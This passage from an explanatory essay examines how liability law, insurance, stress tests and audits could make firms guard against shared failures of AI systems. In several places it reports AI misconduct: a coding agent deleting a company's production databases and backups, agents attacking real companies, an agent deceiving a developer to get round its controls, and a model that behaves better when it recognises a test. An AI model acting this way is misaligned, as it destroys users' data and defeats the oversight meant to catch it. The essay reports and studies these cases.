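The premium also has to depend on which system the firm uses. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use the lean system and half use a hedged one that never causes such a disaster. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone at least $5 million. A firm that switches to the hedged system then gives up $3 million a year and gets no discount. If insurance is voluntary, this may also lead to adverse selection, in which careful firms stop buying insurance because they are paying for other firms' risks, and the insurer is left with the dangerous ones.

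### Who has to pay

American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test called the Hand formula. The hedged system costs $3 million more a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a firm that rejects it is negligent. But a court can reach this conclusion only if it can estimate the 1 percent. Under strict liability, which applies to some unusually dangerous activities, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was.

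Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by its chatbot, and that the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false claims in its AI search summaries. Legal risk is also shared across firms, because one ruling can change the legal standard for thousands of them at once (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*).

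The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a producer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

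The directive does little for the factory in the earlier examples. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data but not for purely economic losses. A factory that loses a month's profit because its purchasing agent failed has to rely on its contract with the developer or its own insurance. Producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence, which member states can restrict, weakens the reward for hedging against surprises nobody foresaw. The directive does not require producers to carry insurance, so a firm with few assets still has little to lose.

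To make such firms pay before a disaster, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, when a smaller accident shows that a firm has taken a catastrophic risk. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* also proposes larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

Suppose the lean system has a 20 percent chance each year of a small accident that does $1 million of harm and exposes the same flaw. A disaster would leave $900 million of harm unpaid, an expected shortfall of $9 million a year. If the court adds $45 million to the damages for each small accident, the firm can expect to pay that $9 million a year from money it has. The lean system then costs it about $10.2 million a year in expected damages, so the firm chooses the hedged one.

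Weil's proposal requires courts to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. It also requires small accidents to happen first. A flaw that sometimes harms one customer and occasionally harms thousands would produce them, but a flaw that appears only when every copy fails at once would give courts no earlier case. The proposal may also make firms harder to insure. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, note that limiting punitive damages would make liability more insurable and that scholars disagree about which effect matters more.

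### Why shared failure strains insurance

An insurer relies on good and bad luck cancelling out across many customers. Suppose it sells n policies, each with a probability q of a claim for an amount L in a given year, and the claims on any two policies have a correlation of r. The variance of the average loss per policy follows the same formula as the average behaviour of similar AI traders:

L² × q(1 − q) × [(1 − r)/n + r].

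If L is $10 million and q is 1 percent, the average policy costs the insurer $100,000 a year whatever the correlation. But the standard deviation around that average, shown in the table, depends heavily on r:

| Number of policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $99,000 | $140,000 | $328,000 |
| 1,000 | $31,000 | $104,000 | $316,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $315,000 |

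Selling more policies steadily reduces the uncertainty when claims are independent, but hardly reduces it when r is 0.1.

With a correlation of 0.1, once one customer has a claim, the chance that another has one rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. This could happen if each customer had a 0.9 percent chance of its own failure, and a shared base model had a 0.1 percent chance of failing and causing a loss for everyone. In most years, 1,000 customers would then claim about $90 million in total, but in a year when the base model failed they would claim $10 billion. That equals a hundred years of premiums at $100,000 per policy.

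To be sure of paying, the insurer needs access to $10 billion at all times. If that costs 5 percent a year, it adds $500,000 to the price of each policy, five times the expected loss. An insurer that ignored the base model could charge far less and would probably stay profitable for centuries. Insurers can therefore become lean maximizers themselves, and customers would struggle to notice. European rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, which would not cover an event with a one-in-1,000 chance each year.

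Three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80 percent of the business market for base models, according to Trout and colleagues. They note that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another developer, though this protects better against outages than against mistakes the models share.

An executive at the broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

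### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither expressly covered nor excluded them. Insurers had not priced this risk, so a customer could replace a careful system with a lean one without paying a higher premium.

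Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders for injury and damage. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). Another, CG 40 48, leaves physical harm covered (aicentral, *The coverage gap*).

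Some insurers want to go further. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion, so a filing does not prove that customers have lost cover.

In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, and most customers had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, said that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were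 adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

Other insurers are adding cover. CFC has written AI into its professional and cyber policies, Rosanes reports. Leading cyber insurers have also confirmed that they cover security failures caused by AI, but often with a low cap. A policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A few firms sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. The firm with $100 million in assets would be better off with the lean system even with the larger policy.

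### Cyber policies after the summer's incidents

The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 exposed another gap in cyber insurance. By late August, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing and rewording their cyber policies (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). They had to decide whether an AI agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

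Most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses. If the agent exploits one and exposes private data, the company suffers a loss even though nobody broke in.

In April, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, along with their backups. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had valid credentials, so an insurance policy that covers only losses caused by an intruder might not pay.

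A separate backup that the agent could not reach would have limited this loss. Such a backup is the simplest kind of reserve, and an insurer can check for it before selling a policy. A company without one would then pay a higher premium every year or be refused cover.

### Mapping the gaps

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public documents. The insurers' position was visible in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. The updated June version classes 53 percent of those 461 as covered, 28 percent as unclear and 20 percent as excluded.

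These figures describe the cover insurers advertise rather than what they pay out. If a product page mentioned false output from a model, for example, the researchers counted that threat as covered without seeing the contract. They say a check of the contracts would find substantially less cover. The percentages also count combinations of threats and products, so they do not show what share of likely losses is covered.

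A companion study by the same group compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because it happens slowly, but the comparison suggests that insurers do not decide what to cover from recorded losses alone.

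Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when a shared base model fails. They regard this as the only new problem in insuring AI. A single customer might have a valid claim after such a failure, but nobody has arranged funding to pay thousands of such claims.

They compare six possible remedies and expect them to develop roughly in order of difficulty. Model developers already promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, and customers can arrange a second model. Pools in which similar companies insure one another could come next, followed by shared funds among insurers. Investors could also buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a good return but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. The last remedy is a government guarantee.

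Of these, only a second model makes the shared failure itself less likely. Leung and colleagues stress that the spare capacity has to be available when it is needed. If every customer of a failed model switched to the same rival at once, the rival might not be able to serve them all.

### A proposed insurance system

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research organisation GovAI in July 2026, sets out how insurers could cover far more of this risk. Its lead author works for AIUC, whose founding team came partly from Anthropic and METR (Fortune, 2025). According to Rosanes, critics have pointed out that AIUC would profit from a larger market. The co-authors include people at large insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

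Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of incidents and near misses, and to model how one failure could cause many claims. They also call for common safety standards and clearer contracts. Before selling a policy, an insurer would test the customer's AI system, including by attacking it and by feeding one agent's faulty output to the others. The results would help set the price. Testing would continue while the policy ran, and investigators would look for the causes of any loss.

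They suggest calculating the premium as

severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the size of a typical loss, and exposure is the amount of use. The system term adjusts the price for the customer's safeguards, the sector term for its line of business, and the shared-risk term for how likely the customer is to fail along with others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer's expected loss is $100,000 a year before these adjustments. Good safeguards multiply it by 0.8, the sector has no effect, and the insurer's profit margin is 10 percent. If dependence on one base model multiplies the price by 1.5, the premium is about $133,000. If a tested backup model lowers that factor to 1.2, the premium falls to about $107,000. A backup that costs $20,000 a year then saves the customer about $27,000 a year in premiums, even if the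 main model never fails. The benefit appears in the same accounts as the cost, so competition can favour the backup before any shock.

But Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by base model failures. An insurer that follows this advice has no reason to give a discount for a backup. The customer would bear the loss itself, so the backup would again save it no money in an ordinary year.

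Trout and colleagues expect almost no private insurance for disasters that cost more than about $50 billion. They take American nuclear power as a model. After an accident, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers a further portion. AI developers could form a similar mutual insurer. Each would then have a financial reason to inspect its rivals, because it would help pay for their disasters.

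If developers do not pay for the government's layer, they are in the same position as the firm with $100 million in assets, because someone else bears the harm above a certain amount. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already bear this risk, since they could hardly refuse to help after a catastrophe.

### Do insurers make technology safer?

Insurers have helped make some technologies safer. In 1894, American property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards and tested equipment against them. No law required manufacturers to comply, but insurers and shops came to expect the laboratory's mark on equipment, and building codes later adopted many of its standards.

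Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling claims records after premiums rose in the 1970s. They used the records to find safer methods, and doctors who adopted them got premium discounts of 15 to 25 percent. By the 1990s, deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues report that experts widely regard the project as a major cause of the decline, though medicine also improved in other ways during those decades.

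Electrical fires and deaths under anaesthesia usually happen one at a time, so insurers had many separate cases to learn from. Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison for rare disasters. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers had employed engineers and inspected the plants, which suggests that insurers can estimate a rare danger without waiting for claims. But an AI agent, unlike a reactor that runs for decades, may change several times during a one-year policy.

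The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers can do the work of safety regulators. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurance spreads losses well but that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to prevent them.

The record of cyber insurance supports their doubts, and much of the evidence comes from Trout and colleagues. For years, insurers kept their claims data to themselves because each hoped to price risks better than its rivals, and major insurers set up a joint data company only in 2021. After a breach, lawyers have sometimes kept investigators' findings private because the findings could be used to prove negligence. This protects the insurer and its customer in court but prevents other firms from learning what went wrong. Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28 percent of their losses in an average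 breach.

Insurers did eventually make customers safer in some ways. Many now require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. But Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, before a surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's data until it pays) sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. When premiums are low and insurers are competing for customers, an insurer that demands costly precautions can lose business to one that requires fewer.

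AI insurers may learn less from this experience than they hope. Hinton cites Kenneally's figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents, though Kenneally has an interest in selling new controls. Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another only a fifth of businesses reported a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The gap is large, although the surveys covered different groups.

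The case for insurance is therefore strongest for dangers that cause frequent, separate losses or that an inspector can see, such as a backup within an agent's reach. It is weaker for shared failures, which insurers prefer to exclude. Even for visible dangers, an insurer that checks carefully has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its customers may not see the benefit for years. Trout and colleagues accept that competition alone will not solve this. They want regulators and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to press every insurer to demand the same minimum precautions.

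## Institutions: mandatory stress tests and audits

A regulator can also require a precaution directly, without relying on courts or insurers to price it. In a stress test, the regulator estimates whether a firm or system would survive a severe but plausible shock, and restricts any that would not. The ability to survive the shock therefore affects the result of every review, even if the shock does not happen for decades.

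### How often to test

In the earlier example, where a shared shock had a 1 percent chance each round of destroying every stake, the all-in family grew fastest until the first shock. A regulator can find this kind of risk in advance by calculating what each family would have left if it lost everything it had staked. The all-in family would have nothing, a family that stakes 97 percent of its money would have 3 percent, and a family that stakes half, as a single gambler following the Kelly rule would, would have half.

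The all-in family's lead keeps growing until the test removes it. The table assumes that all the families start with the same amount and that no real shock occurs before the test.

| Rounds between tests | All-in family's wealth compared with the family that stakes half | All-in family's wealth compared with the family that stakes 97% | Chance that a real shock comes before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
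| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.04 times | 4% |
| 20 | 38 times | 1.2 times | 18% |
| 69 | 290,000 times | 2.0 times | 50% |

If only the all-in and half-staking families compete, the all-in family holds about two thirds of their combined money after four rounds. After 20 rounds it holds 97 percent, so a regulator that shut it down would close almost the whole market. Frequent tests make their results easier to enforce because a family that fails is still small enough to shut down.

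The regulator can test who would survive a shock without knowing its probability, but it needs a rough estimate of that probability to decide how large a reserve to require. The best reserve in this example is 3 percent, and requiring too much does little harm, since a 10 percent reserve lowers long-run growth only from about 43 to 41 percent a round. But if the average gain is 2 percent a round, the best reserve is 51 percent, and a family that keeps 10 percent would pass despite being far too lean.

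### How banks take the test

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests mandatory for the largest American banks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (2021) describes the procedure. The Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession, projects how each bank's loans and investments would perform in it, and calculates how much equity the bank would have left to absorb further losses. Equity is the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes.

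Suppose a bank has $10 billion of equity, a stress test's scenario costs it $4 billion, and it must have at least $4.5 billion left. It passes with $6 billion. But if it also plans to pay its shareholders $2 billion, it would be left with $4 billion and would fail. According to American Action Forum's *Stress tests results indicate banks are well insulated against shock* (2018), one phase of the 2018 tests measured whether a bank could absorb the hypothetical losses, and a stricter one examined its capital plans. The Federal Reserve used the results to decide which banks could pay dividends or buy back shares. A bank that failed stayed open, but its shareholders lost income that year, before any recession occurred.

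### Did tested banks become safer?

Banks with more than $50 billion in assets doubled their common equity after the first stress tests in 2009, adding more than $750 billion, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Fed’s Proposed Stress Testing Changes Are a Mixed Bag* (2018). Other rules introduced after the financial crisis also required more capital, so the tests explain only part of the increase. The same brief suggests that regular tests may also prevent complacency as people forget the last crisis.

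*Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks cut their lending, especially to relatively risky borrowers. This supports the prediction that tested banks would reduce their own risk, rather than the alternative that they would lend more to risky borrowers, who pay higher interest. It is good evidence that the tests changed behaviour before any shock, though it cannot show that the banks would survive a crisis unlike the one tested.

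It is less clear how much this safety costs the economy. Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, compared the capital implied by the Federal Reserve's tests with that implied by the banks' own models. They found that the additional capital did not appear to restrict loan growth unduly. This need not contradict Acharya and colleagues, because a bank can lend less to risky customers without lending less overall. Berrospide and Edge write that economists broadly agree the reforms made banks more resilient, but have not settled how much they reduced lending.

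Some of the risk moved to small banks. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2018) found that tested banks lent less to small businesses, while small banks gained market share in the places that had relied on the tested banks. This may be an improvement if small banks fail independently of one another, but less so if they all make the same kind of loan.

Regulators can also weaken their own tests. In *Stress testing and bank lending*, Shapiro and Zeng (2023) argue that banks learn something from each test about how strict the next will be, and that a regulator that wants more lending may run a softer test. A government that wants companies to adopt AI quickly would likewise be tempted to soften its tests of AI systems.

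### Proposals for AI in British finance

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. Neither regulator was running such tests at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

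The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI but rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She described several projects:

- The Bank is working out how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, and will use the results in its wider stress tests.
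- It is adding AI scenarios to tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns.
- With foreign counterparts, it is developing simulations of when AI trading agents would act alike and make a crisis worse.

Only the simulations deal directly with agents that fail together in a market. A fall in the price of AI companies' shares could hurt a bank that used no AI. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test that each firm must pass, or to any penalty for failing.

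The committee also wanted the government to place major AI and cloud providers under the rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. This would let regulators supervise a base model's developer as well as the banks that depend on it. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

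### Audits in Illinois and California

American states have chosen audits over stress tests. An audit checks whether a company follows certain rules, whereas a stress test checks whether it would survive a shock. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor assesses the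 developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Each developer writes its own plan, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak plan. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised attacks or crimes, or a model that evades control. If a thousand purchasing agents made the same mistake and stopped an industry, this definition would not cover it.

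A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. OpenAI's revenue was reported in August at $40 billion a year, which is about $3 million every 40 minutes. The published findings may matter more than the penalty, because customers, insurers and courts can use them.

An annual audit is also slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. The act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model, but developers make these assessments themselves. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get round its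 controls.

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer may still want an assessment, because a court hearing a claim for harm can consider the fact that an audit followed the recognised standards, although this does not decide the case. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies with substantial assets to lose in a lawsuit.

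The second law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to discourage auditors from trying to please a future employer.

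### Promises without a penalty

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could examine a model during training, months before an annual auditor would see it. The gap that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring shows how useful such access can be. However, an evaluator who can report a problem but cannot delay a release has less influence over the release than the Federal Reserve has over a bank's dividends.

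On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that finds the auditor too costly could stop cooperating, just as Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to pause.

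### Systems that recognise a test

An AI agent may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a bank's loans stay the same when an examiner looks at them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

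Suppose an agent refuses a dangerous shortcut 99 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 80 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will refuse in 97 percent of tests but only 80 percent of real cases.

More realistic tests reduce this gap, but agents that cannot tell tests from real situations may treat a real emergency as an exercise. Some of the models in the Irregular incidents attacked real companies after being told that they were in a simulation. Evaluators can instead compare test results with records of ordinary work, or run a drill in which a factory actually stops buying from its main supplier for a day.

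Physical reserves are harder to fake. An inspector can count spare parts, read the contract with a second supplier, or restore a database from its backup, and the results don't depend on what the agent believes about the test. Stress tests are therefore more reliable for checking whether a reserve exists than for predicting whether an agent will use it sensibly.

### Training to the test

Developers can train a system on the test scenarios they expect. If every test closes the largest supplier, an agent can learn to keep a backup only for that supplier. This is useful if the largest supplier is the main danger, but the test result will overstate how well the agent copes with other surprises. Similarly, if the all-in family knew the date of each test, it could hold back 3 percent in that round and stake everything in the other three.

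The remedy is to keep the test dates and scenarios secret. Suppose there are 20 plausible shocks and an agent can survive 15 of them. If the regulator announces one of those 15 in advance, the agent always passes. If the regulator draws three of the 20 at random and the agent must survive all three, it passes about 40 percent of the time, and its chance of passing four such tests in a row is about 2.5 percent. The regulator also has to replace old scenarios, because developers will train on the ones they have seen. Secret tests still cannot reveal a weakness to a shock that is not on the list.

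### One test for every system

A shared test can also make firms more alike. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019) found that the largest banks' portfolios became more similar after the tests began. Banks with poor results tended to move towards the portfolios of banks that had done well. Each bank may have become safer in a recession like the one tested, but a shock outside the scenario could now hurt more banks at once. AI developers could converge faster, since they can all train on the same published scenarios.

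Testing systems separately can also miss a failure that occurs only when they act together. Suppose 1,000 factories each need 100,000 parts a year, and every purchasing agent plans to switch to the same second supplier if the first one closes. Each agent passes a separate test because the second supplier could serve one more factory. But if that supplier can make only 20 million extra parts a year, the factories would get an average of 20,000 parts each after a real closure.

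Regulators therefore also need to run the systems together. The Bank of England's planned simulations of AI traders would do this for financial markets. Breeden suggests they could also explore how to write agents' objectives so that the agents take account of the public interest. A regulator could also give developers different scenarios, so that they don't all prepare for the same shock. In the factories' case, a joint test would reveal the shortage while there was still time to find a third supplier.
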